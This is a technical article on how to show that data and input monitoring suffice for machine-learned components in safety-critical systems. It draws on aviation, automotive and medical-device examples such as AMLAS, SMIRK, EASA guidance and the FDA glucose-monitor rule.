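*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats a divergence from the target distribution below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a failure. These limits are engineering guidance, not regulation. In the paper's simulation data, the altitude difference filled 89.65% of its 100 intervals but failed with a divergence of 1.04, because most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude,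 while the target distribution was spread over 2,800 feet in each direction.

The target was an assumption based on expert knowledge. Stefani and colleagues note that real encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so the poor result is partly due to a poor target. They recommend real operational data as the best basis for a target, followed by simulations, physical reasoning and expert judgement.

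They also tried the chi-squared test, which checks whether chance alone could explain a deviation. With very large data sets, it rejects even trivial deviations. For example, a split of 50.2% to 49.8% instead of 50% to 50% passes easily with 1,000 rows but fails with 1.97 million. The test also assumes that rows are independent, which successive rows from one simulated flight are not.

Checking one parameter at a time would also miss the gap in the hypothetical train's archive, because the archive could have the right share of heavy loads and the right share of hot days but no records of heavy loads on hot days.

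### What the MLEAP project found

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks developers to show that their data are complete and representative, but its guidance does not specify how to measure either property. EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from Airbus Protect, the French testing institute LNE and the software company Numalis. *MLEAP Final report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

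The team identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 publications and tools. It tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions
- finding damage such as dents and lightning strikes in pictures of aircraft
- keeping drones away from other aircraft

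The full report lists the methods tried on these tasks. Some examined the data directly, for example by measuring entropy or compressing many quantities into a few. Another, neuron coverage, measured how much of a trained network the data activated. A risk-based method compared how often different conditions occurred, such as ranges of aircraft speed, or male and female speakers in the speech data.

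The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but those tried on numerical representations of speech did not. None could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors, and experts had to interpret all the results carefully. Galibert and colleagues nevertheless call the results encouraging, because they had to dismiss few methods. They recommend using the ODD to decide which data to collect and then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing. MLEAP therefore produced a way to organise the assessment but no score that would certify a data set as sufficient.

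### Learning curves and generalisation bounds

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Suppose the invented predictor has an error rate of 8% after training on 1,000 windows, 4% after 10,000 and 2% after 100,000. If every further tenfold increase halved the error, reaching 0.1% would require about two billion windows.

Small measurement errors can greatly change this forecast. If the third result were 2.2% instead of 2%, an equally smooth curve through the three points would level off at 0.7%, and no amount of similar data would reach 0.1%. With 3,000 independent test windows, the standard error of a 2% result is about 0.26 percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell the two curves apart.

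A learning curve can help a developer decide whether to collect another 100,000 windows. Its shape depends on the model and the mix of conditions, so it can't supply a minimum for other models or tasks. A curve that has levelled off on light loads in summer may start falling again when the developer adds heavy loads.

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training examples. In a simple version, training chooses one of N possible models by their results on n independent examples. With 95% confidence, the chosen model's true error rate then exceeds its training error by at most

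√((ln N + ln 20)/(2n)).

N matters because the more models there are to choose from, the more likely one of them is to fit the examples by luck. The table shows how many examples keep the difference below one percentage point.

| What the data determine | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the model was fixed beforehand | 15,000 |
| One of 1,000 possible alarm limits | 50,000 |
| 50 parameters of 8 bits each | 1.4 million |
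| A million parameters of 32 bits each | 110 billion |

Large neural networks often work well with far fewer than 110 billion examples. The bound is true but very loose, because it allows for the worst model that training could have chosen. Galibert and colleagues obtained precise results for moderately sized networks with some more refined bounds, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that models with better values on some measures used in such bounds perform worse on new data.

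A tight bound can support a claim about inputs if the examples are independent and the inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. If either condition fails, the bound gives no protection, however many examples there are. A loose bound doesn't show that a model needs more data.

### How many readings a monitor needs

A monitor that tests for a shift in the average reading also needs enough data. A drift test on a short window will miss small shifts, just as the three-standard-deviation rule can never flag a value among ten or fewer readings.

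Suppose the monitor may raise a false alarm in 0.1% of its checks and must detect a real upward shift with a probability of 90%. For normally distributed readings, the false-alarm rate puts the limit 3.09 standard errors above the usual average. To exceed this limit 90% of the time, the shifted average must lie another 1.28 standard errors higher. The shift must therefore equal 4.37 standard errors. The standard error of n independent readings is 1/√n of their standard deviation, so a shift of δ standard deviations requires

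n = (4.37/δ)².

For half a standard deviation, this gives 77 readings. The monitor has to wait for them, and the delay depends on how quickly independent readings arrive.

| Shift in standard deviations | Independent readings needed | Delay with one every ten seconds | Delay with one every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 1 | 20 | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| 0.5 | 77 | 13 minutes | 13 hours |
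| 0.4 (the new grease) | 120 | 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| 0.25 | 306 | 51 minutes | 51 hours |

The last column is more realistic for the invented train, because a bearing's temperature changes little in ten seconds. If all 64 bearings had the new grease, combining their readings would shorten the delay, but by less than a factor of 64 because the bearings share speed and weather.

Shortening the window leads to more false alarms or more missed shifts. Even the shortest delay for detecting a shift of half a standard deviation, 13 minutes, is too long for a failing bearing, which would warm by 77 °C in that time at 1 °C every ten seconds.

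### Simulated data

Simulation can provide conditions that are too rare or dangerous to record. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a survey in which combining carefully generated driving scenes with real ones made perception systems more robust. Engineers can use a list of empty cells to decide what to simulate. For the invented train, they could simulate a bearing overheating at 160 km/h under a heavy load.

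The main objection is that someone must first show that the simulated data are representative. Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector only on synthetic images and left the available real footage out of the test, because using it would have required adapting the model. This was reasonable for comparing monitors, but the 20.2% error rate is weak evidence of how the detector would perform with a real camera.

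More simulations don't remove the objection. If the predictor recognised 3,000 simulated overheating bearings without a miss, its miss rate would be below 0.1% for simulated bearings. But all 3,000 would rely on the same model of how heat spreads, and an error in that model could make them all unrealistic in the same way. The direct evidence for real bearings would still be the 40 recordings and their 7.2% limit on the miss rate.

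Those recordings can help test the simulator. The developer can simulate each journey with its actual speed, load and weather, and compare the simulated temperatures with the recorded ones. If real bearings reach 120 °C five minutes sooner than simulated ones, the simulator makes the predictor's task too easy. Close agreement would justify more trust in the simulator under similar conditions, but the developer needs it mainly for conditions without recordings. Heating a few real bearings on a test rig under those conditions would test it more directly.

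A failure in simulation can be useful even before anyone has validated the simulator. If the predictor misses a fire simulated under heavy load in a heatwave, engineers can reproduce that case on the rig and find out whether the predictor or the simulator is wrong.

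## How an input guarantee supports a safety argument

Recordings, rig tests and monitors each provide evidence about one part of a system. A safety argument has to connect that evidence to the claim that the whole system is acceptably safe. If the system relies on an input-data guarantee, the argument needs five premises:

1. Software can measure whether the condition holds.
2. The monitor detects violations at a known rate.
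3. The learned component performs well enough whenever the condition holds.
4. The fallback is safe.
5. All of this stays true in service.

### Objections and replies

Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a requirement that is too vague to check. Engineers have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or hidden the person may be, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. But a measurable condition can still leave out something important, as with the stuck sensor and the new grease on the hypothetical train. The developer can argue that the condition doesn't have to exclude every bad input, because bad inputs that satisfy it count towards the predictor's failure rate, provided the test data contain them in realistic proportions. This argument holds for stuck sensors if the archive contains them, but not for a grease that no train has used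 yet.

Engineers can measure the monitor's detection rate for faults they know how to produce. If they unplug a sensor 300 times and the monitor responds every time, they can claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of such failures. That figure applies only to unplugged sensors, and other faults may not have been tested at all. Before the accident on Qantas Flight 72, for example, nobody had tested pairs of spikes in sensor data.

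Inputs from outside the intended scope are even harder to account for. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that developers can measure how often a detector for such inputs wrongly rejects familiar ones, but not what share of unfamiliar ones it detects, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues would still install these detectors as a last line of defence, but they doubt that safety calculations should include their effect. They do count simple checks whose effect can be measured, such as using GPS to find out whether a car that recognises German road signs has left Germany.

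The component's failure rate depends on how often difficult inputs occur. Burton points out that nobody can fully know how often they occur in a task as complex as driving, so a measured failure rate only approximates the rate in service. Developers can test difficult conditions separately and narrow the guarantee where the results are poor. If the predictor did badly with heavy loads in a heatwave, the developer could add a condition that excludes that combination. Those windows would count as violations and the fallback would handle them, which would reduce availability.

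The fallback can fail too. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a car whose pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight. When the light drops below a set level, the car hands control back to the driver, who may not be ready. On the train, a network failure that makes the readings stale also disables the fixed 100 °C alarm, which depends on those readings. The bearing guarantee therefore includes a speed limit, which needs no temperature reading. A fallback is most convincing if it works without the failed input and engineers have tested it under the faults that trigger it.

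A sound safety argument can stop being valid even if the software doesn't change. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a sign recogniser becomes more likely over time to encounter something outside its scope, because authorities redesign signs and new kinds of buildings and road users appear. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the key assumptions throughout operation and to prepare a response in case one fails. Monitoring detects only changes that affect a monitored quantity, so it can miss concept drift, such as a switch to bearings that fail sooner at the same temperatures.

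### The argument in numbers

Let f be the chance of a dangerous output when the condition holds, v the chance of a violation, d the share of violations that the monitor detects, and r the chance that the fallback fails when it takes over. Danger can then arise in three ways:

- The condition holds but the component fails. The chance of this is at most f.
- The monitor misses a violation. The chance is v(1 − d), and the calculation counts every such case as dangerous.
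- The monitor detects a violation but the fallback fails. The chance is vdr.

The total is therefore at most

f + v(1 − d) + vdr.

Suppose f = 0.00001, v = 0.001, d = 0.99 and r = 0.01. The total is then about 0.00003, or 30 in a million. The table shows how changing some of these values affects the total.

| Case (per million outputs) | Component fails | Monitor misses a violation | Fallback fails | Total |
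|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| d = 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 9 | 119 |
| r = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 99 | 119 |
| d = 0.9 and a perfect component | 0 | 100 | 9 | 109 |

Reducing the detection rate from 99% to 90% quadruples the total to about 0.00012, and even a perfect component would then reduce that total by less than a tenth. A less reliable fallback has the same effect. Engineers who measure r in drills with healthy equipment may underestimate it, because a common-cause failure, such as a weak power supply, can both violate the condition and disable the fallback.

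Counting every undetected violation as dangerous is pessimistic, because most bearings are healthy and a missed violation on a healthy bearing does no harm. The developer could multiply the probability of an undetected violation by the small chance that a bearing is overheating, but only if overheating and violations are unrelated. They may well be related, since a failing bearing vibrates and can shake its sensors loose.

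Engineers can estimate part of each quantity.

| Quantity | What they can usually estimate | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| f | The failure rate in ordinary windows | The miss rate for overheating bearings, since showing 0.00001 would take about 300,000 of them without a miss |
| v | The rate of violations that the monitor flags | The rate of violations that it misses |
| d | The detection rate for faults they can produce | The detection rate for unforeseen faults |
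| r | The failure rate in drills | The effect of rare causes that nobody has included in a drill |

The estimate of v, the rate of violations per window, depends on d, the fraction of violations the monitor detects. The same log, with 99 correctly flagged violations in 100,000 windows, gives a v of 0.001 if the monitor detects 99% of violations and about 0.002 if it detects only half.

Unforeseen faults also lower d directly. If 95% of violations are of known kinds, and the monitor detects 99% of those but none of the others, the overall detection rate is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The total then rises from 30 to 79 in a million, though the 5% share of unknown kinds is a guess.

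### The data stage of AMLAS

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, helps developers build a safety argument for a learned component. It has six stages, from scoping to deployment. The third covers the data used to build and test the model and begins with written requirements for four properties of that data.

| Property | What the requirement covers | Example |
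|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data match the place of use | Pictures for a car's detector come from the height of the car's own camera |
| Completeness | Which conditions the data include | Pictures show sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting |
| Accuracy | How correct the measurements and labels are | The label gives a pedestrian's position as the point closest to the road |
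| Balance | How the cases are distributed | Medical records include enough patients of each sex |

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the last two properties with medical cases. In one study of eye disease, a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. In another case, men made up 93.6% of the patients in the data for a model that detects acute kidney failure, although doctors would use the model for both sexes.

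The developers then write a report justifying why data that meet the requirements would be enough to build a model that meets its safety requirements. Next, they assemble separate data sets for development, their own tests and independent verification. They log how they collected and processed the data. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep these data from the developers, who might otherwise fix the individual cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

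Validation compares all three data sets with the requirements. For example, if a component distinguishes 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of concealment, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The developers might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They don't have to fill every such gap, but they must document and justify any they leave.

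The safety argument divides the claim that the data are sufficient into two narrower claims, that the requirements are adequate and that the data meet them. Both are necessary because data can fully meet a poor requirement, such as one that sets separate shares for heavy loads and hot days but none for heavy loads on hot days. The justification report can prompt someone to notice such a gap before the developers collect the data.

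AMLAS sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient", so developers and reviewers have to judge what is sufficient. Kläs and colleagues criticise the lack of a way to estimate how much a documented shortcoming in the data changes measured performance. The data stage mainly supports the premise about the component's performance. Live inputs belong to the deployment stage, when developers monitor the assumptions and log the erroneous inputs and outputs they expect.

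### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to an experimental pedestrian emergency-braking system. They published the complete safety case for its learned component, along with the software and about 185 GB of data, so outsiders can examine every step.

SMIRK runs in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a learned pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. Rules then reject physically absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the result passes these checks with enough confidence.

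The monitor runs only after a detection, so it can prevent needless braking but can't reveal a pedestrian the detector has missed. When it rejects an image, the car doesn't brake and the driver has to act. Borg and colleagues consider a missed pedestrian highly controllable because the driver can still brake, whereas they say a driver could do nothing about sudden needless braking. The safety of this fallback therefore depends on an attentive driver.

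The ODD is deliberately small. It consists of single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The 20 data requirements cover the four AMLAS properties. For example, the pictures must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the labelled box around a pedestrian must contain the whole body and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

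To meet these requirements, Borg and colleagues scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, varying their speed, direction and position. They added 20 scenarios for each of five simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, for which the car should not brake. Automated checks then confirmed properties such as the range of distances and compared the colours of new pictures with those of existing ones, which would reveal a batch taken at night.

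Four of the eight figures are men, three are women and one is a child. Borg and colleagues based these proportions on fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden but raised the share of women for fairness. They divided the data so that no figure appeared in more than one set. The detector learned from only two men and one woman, and the child appeared only in the verification data. This split makes the verification a harder and more informative test, but it also means that the balance of the whole collection is weak evidence about the balance of the training data.

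The monitor is an autoencoder that rejects any image it can't rebuild accurately enough. The table shows its effect in the developers' own tests, for the 105,588 images within 80 metres.

| Result | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 101,320 | 101,300 |
| False detections | 444 | 13 |
| Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |

The requirements allowed at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images. The detector alone produced 0.42, and adding the monitor reduced this to 0.012, so the safety case depends on the monitor. The monitor rejected every cone and sphere. The 13 remaining false detections were images of real pedestrians in which the predicted box overlapped too little with the correct one, so braking might still have been right.

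These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 139,526 test images come from 1,272 scenarios with only two adults and two shapes. The shapes account for just 40 of those scenarios. If each counts as one trial, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 7.2% on the share of such objects the monitor misses. That limit applies only to simulated cones and spheres, and the autoencoder could respond quite differently to a dog or a fallen branch.

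The 20 additional misses may also be more serious than they appear, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. A single wrong rejection could therefore prevent braking for a pedestrian throughout an encounter. Counting encounters instead of images would measure this risk more directly. Borg and colleagues switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

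The tests of the whole system used 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions to cover every pair of conditions. Another 13 scenarios covered the pairs for simple shapes. The scenarios were repeated with random changes of up to 10% in all numerical values.

Borg and colleagues claim sufficient evidence for the learned component within this small ODD, but they state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks and people sitting or lying on the road, and it relies on other systems to detect large animals. Borg and colleagues also warn that simulated training data are especially weak as examples of non-pedestrians, and claims about needless braking depend on such examples.

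### Adjusting a failure rate for scope and data quality

Kläs and colleagues combine test results with out-of-scope use, detection during operation and wrong labels in one calculation. In their invented example, a car's sign recogniser may overlook a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. The developers test it on 100,000 pictures of stop signs and require 99.99% confidence. If only the test results mattered, they could accept fewer than 149 misses. The table shows how the permitted failure rate in the test changes as the other factors are added one at a time.

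| Factor added | Assumed value | Permitted failure rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20% |
| Use outside the scope | 0.05% of cases, all counted as failures | 0.15% |
| Detection of wrong answers during operation | At least 30% | 0.21% |
| Detection of use outside the scope | 49.5% | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels in the test data | 0.1% of labels, each assumed to hide a failure | 0.15% |

The 30% is a cautious lower limit, calculated from a test in which the monitor detected 85 of about 200 wrong answers. The 49.5% comes from assuming that half of all uses outside the scope occur abroad and that GPS detects 99% of them. In this example, wrong labels weaken the safety argument more than use outside the scope does, even though a developer might not consider them a safety problem.

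The calculation has no equivalent of r. It counts a wrong answer that comes with a warning as safe at the component level, and leaves the rest of the system to respond to the warning. Kläs and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a real application.

An uncertainty wrapper makes a similar adjustment for each input during operation. This is software around a trained model that adds an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. It can group test cases by input quality and use the error rate of the matching group. Suppose the bearing predictor is wrong in 0.5% of windows with all 60 readings and in 4% of those with 54 to 59. If there is also a 1% chance that the train is outside the predictor's scope, and every answer there counts as wrong, the estimates are

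1 − 0.995 × 0.99 = 1.5% and 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 5.0%.

The control function could then use the predictor below a limit of 2% and the fallback above it. The wrapper makes the effect of missing readings explicit, but someone still has to justify the 1% figure.

### Separate estimates for separate situations

*CUBICS* divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dusk, and keeps a separate estimate of the component's performance in each. With s successes in n trials, its usual settings give

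uncertainty = 2/(n + 2) and expected success rate = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected rate is 50%. Both change as evidence arrives. If the system assigns 80% probability to being in one situation and 20% to another, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second.

In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates approached the true success rates but remained least certain for rare situations. A second test ran an object detector on 10,000 pictures of real traffic. The table shows how well it detected people.

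| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog at dawn or dusk. When *CUBICS* combined the separate estimates, the expected rate was still 65.3%, but the uncertainty was about 21 times that of the simple total. The combined figure therefore better indicates that some of the evidence is thin, but a reader needs the separate estimates to see which conditions it is thin for.

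The estimate for fog is uncertain. If the success rate assumed before seeing any data is raised from 10% to 90%, the fog estimate rises from 21.7% to 28.3%, while the estimate for clear daytime hardly changes. Several of the 22 people may also have been in the same picture, which would leave even less independent evidence than the uncertainty suggests. Wrong weather labels can make fog look less difficult than it is by adding successes from clear days to the fog results.

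Ten conditions with five values each would give almost ten million situations, most of them without data. Within a situation, the method gives the same weight to missing a pedestrian in front of the car as to missing a distant, half-hidden one. It also weights old evidence the same as new evidence, so years of good results could hide a recent decline.

For the invented train, *CUBICS* would immediately show that records of heavy loads in a heatwave are missing, because that situation would have an uncertainty of 1. It would show a new grease only if someone had included grease type as a condition.

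### How precise numbers can hide a weak premise

A total can look more precise than the estimates behind it. In the stop-sign example, the 99.99% confidence applies to test results, whereas the 0.05% chance of use outside the scope relies partly on expert judgement. If the true chance were 0.4%, undetected use outside the scope would exceed the permitted 0.2% on its own, even with the GPS check, so the target could not be met whatever the test results. Burton argues more generally that even if every separate test meets its target, concluding that the whole system is safe enough still requires a "leap of faith", which developers can only try to make as small as possible.

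Kläs and colleagues can reply that leaving an uncertain factor out of the calculation is worse, because that amounts to setting the factor to zero. A weak premise can be just as easy to miss in an argument made only in words. Kläs and colleagues also pair the calculation with a separate argument that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so developers can't use a good total to justify omitting a practicable safeguard.

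The target also needs justification. Dong and colleagues derive a component's target from the hazards of the whole system, and suggest comparing the tolerable risk with that of human operators or systems without machine learning.

Once a target is set, engineers can use the calculation to find what value the least certain number needs to have. If the train's target is 50 dangerous cases in a million, and f, v and r have the values given earlier, the monitor must detect at least 97% of all violations. A reviewer can then ask what evidence shows that the monitor meets this figure, including for violations caused by unforeseen faults. This is more useful than asking whether a total of 30 in a million sounds low.

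If the evidence is too weak, reducing the number of violations may help more than improving the monitor. If better cables and connectors cut v from 0.001 to 0.0001, a detection rate of 61% would be enough. But if they prevented only faults that the monitor already detects, undetected faults would be as frequent as before.

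## What regulators, standards and law require on record

Developers usually have to choose the permitted failure rate of an input-data guarantee themselves. One exception is a US rule for glucose monitors, which sets numerical rates for sensors whose readings may control insulin doses.

A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor that people with diabetes wear on the skin. It measures glucose every few minutes and can send the readings to a pump that adjusts the insulin dose automatically. If a reading is falsely high, the pump may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already low, which can be fatal, and if it is falsely low, the pump may withhold insulin that the person needs.

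The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places new types of medical device in its strictest class by default, which requires premarket approval. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) moves monitors that send data to other devices to a less demanding class if they meet a list of conditions. FDA first applied these conditions in March 2018, to a Dexcom monitor. They are now in section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

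The manufacturer must run a clinical study that compares the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The accuracy limits for adults are in milligrams of glucose per decilitre (mg/dL).

| Sensor reading | Narrow limit | Wide limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL of the blood value | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
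| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Any | More than 87% within 20% | None |

The rows depend on the sensor's reading and not on the blood value, which suits a pump because the pump knows only the reading.

Each percentage applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so the share observed in the study must be higher. If 75% of 100 independent readings between 70 and 180 were within 15%, the lower end would be about 67% and the monitor would fail. With the same share of 400 readings, the lower end would be about 71% and it would pass. To show that more than 99% of readings are within the wide limit, a manufacturer needs at least 299 independent readings, even if all of them are within it. Readings from one wearer are not independent, so the study needs many wearers.

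### Gross errors and wrong trends

The rule also forbids two gross errors in the study. When the sensor reads below 70, no blood value may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, no blood value may be below 70. Passing the study doesn't guarantee that these errors never happen in use, since even 3,000 independent readings without an error are consistent with a true error rate of 0.1%.

Large errors can also fall just short of the ban. A reading of 175 with a blood value of 69 is not a gross error under the rule, because 175 is below 180. It counts among the fewer than 1% of readings that the rule allows to miss the wide limit. A pump that acted on this reading could give insulin to someone who needs sugar.

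Two further limits apply to the glucose trend, which a pump can use to predict future levels. At most 1% of readings may indicate a rise of more than 1 mg/dL per minute while the blood value is falling by more than 2. The same limit applies in the opposite direction. A pump that projected such a false rise half an hour ahead would be wrong by at least 90 mg/dL if the blood value kept falling at the same rate.

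Other conditions set no numerical limit. The sensor must not leave "clinically significant gaps" in the data, and it must send readings securely at "clinically meaningful time intervals". It must also work acceptably despite foods and medicines that could disturb the measurement. The manufacturer must state on the label how often gaps occurred in the study and how long they lasted, so pump makers can see what to prepare for. The rule does not specify how the pump should respond to a gap or a bad reading.

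All these limits apply whether the dosing algorithm is a fixed formula or a learned component, because they cover only the readings. But the developer of a learned algorithm still has to test how it reacts to errors the rule permits, including several in a row.

### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines. That line had made about 3 million of the sensors in the US, and Abbott estimated that about half of these had already expired or been used. Wearers who trusted a falsely low reading might eat too many carbohydrates, or skip or delay insulin.

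According to an early alert from FDA (2025), Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths by 14 November. Of these, 57 injuries and no deaths were in the US. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026) updated the injury count to 860 as of 7 January 2026 and put the recall in the most serious category. Abbott describes the cases as potentially associated with the fault, so the figures don't show how many people the fault harmed.

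The Libre 3 had met the conditions of the glucose-monitor rule, according to Innolitics' summary of the device's FDA file. A clinical study tests the design and the particular sensors that its participants wear. If one sensor in 50 read far too low, a study of 100 randomly chosen sensors would have a 13% chance of including no faulty ones. A study that ended before the production line developed the fault would miss it. The rule also requires controls during manufacturing and before release to keep the product within its limits, but sensors that could read too low still reached users.

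A pump would also find it hard to detect the faulty values. If a sensor reads 110 when the blood value is 200, the reading is still plausible, and if the error is steady, the trend looks right as well. Abbott advised wearers to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading did not match their symptoms or expectations. The meter provides a second measurement and comes from a different production line, but the check depends on a person noticing that something is wrong.

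### EASA's guidance for aviation

No comparable numerical rule exists for learned components in aircraft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. The most detailed official text is EASA's concept paper of March 2024, a set of numbered objectives that EASA says is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can still refer to it in an individual certification project, so a company that ignores it takes a risk.

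| Objective | What the developer should do | Data covered |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | State quality requirements, including accuracy, origin, protection against corruption and independence of the data sets | Training and test |
| DA-05 | State how software must process the data before they reach the model | Training and live |
| DM-04 | Document the cleaning, including what happens to gaps and outliers | Training |
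| DM-07 | Verify the data at every step | Training and test |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD | Live |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record what the monitors report, and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Live |

The objectives leave room for poor choices. The concept paper suggests, as one way to meet DM-04, filling a gap with a value, generally the mean of the data set. On the invented train, the mean for healthy bearings is 60 °C. If readings went missing while a bearing was at 110 °C, the filled values would make it appear to cool by 50 °C within seconds and then heat up again. The concept paper also calls for a mechanism to ensure that the data still meet their quality requirements after each such step, but this would catch the problem only if those requirements limited the rate of change.

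The concept paper lists keeping, capping and sometimes removing outliers as options, depending on the effect on the quality requirements. The developer chooses but must record the choice, so an assessor can ask why the records of two burning bearings are missing.

EXP-05 covers both the range and the distribution of the inputs, so a developer needs a monitor for each to meet the objective. Software can check a single reading against a range immediately, but if independent readings arrive every ten minutes, it needs about 20 hours to detect a shift in the distribution such as the one caused by the new grease.

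The objective also sets no detection rate and no permitted rate of violations, so a monitor that missed half of all violations could still meet its wording. The developer has to obtain these numbers from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system and include them in the requirements for the learned component, which another objective, DA-02, calls for. A general text could hardly set them, because a missed violation matters much more in a landing system than in a tool that sorts maintenance reports.

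The concept paper lists three purposes for recording. The operator uses the data to check that daily operation is safe, the manufacturer uses them to look for drift, and investigators use them after an accident. Recording should start automatically and let someone reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. On the train, this means keeping at least the ten minutes of readings used for each prediction, as they arrived and before any software filled the gaps.

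Werner and colleagues point out that carmakers use "ODD" for the conditions in which the whole system operates. EASA calls these the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the conditions in which the learned component operates. A supplier's promise that a camera works "within the ODD" therefore means different things to a carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer.

### What EASA has proposed since

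In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for formal specifications. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's plan for this work covers regulations on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and ground equipment, among others.

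On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of the next issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds systems that operate with no person present, and learning methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A component that learns this way collects data through its own actions, so the developer can't simply check a complete dataset before training begins.

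In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals and did not list the second, announced for 2026, among its recent work. An industry standard, ED-324, is meant to provide a process for certifying learned components, and Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published in 2026.

The September paper also explains how much evidence EASA considers proportionate. A tool may need no qualification of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. For example, if a learned tool suggests which aircraft parts to inspect but mechanics inspect every part anyway, a bad input does little harm. Once mechanics skip parts on the tool's advice, they rely on its inputs, and the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk.

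### Standards for cars and for data in general

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. A PAS (publicly available specification) is less formal than a full international standard, and carmakers can choose whether to follow it. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* gives its scope as unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by faults or insufficient outputs of the vehicle's AI elements.

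The specification covers the effect of outside elements, such as a roadside camera that detects objects and reports them to cars, but not how those elements are developed. A carmaker who follows it therefore has to consider what happens if the camera reports a pedestrian in the wrong place, but the specification gives no assurance that the camera's maker developed it carefully. An input-data guarantee from the camera's operator could fill that gap.

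In a paper on driving data sets from the chipmaker Qualcomm, Abbaspour and colleagues turned the specification's advice into a life cycle for data. It runs from collection and labelling to maintenance and includes an analysis of the hazards that an inadequate data set can cause. For example, if a model combines camera and lidar data before detecting objects, and the two sensors' clocks differ, the model may learn from the mismatch.

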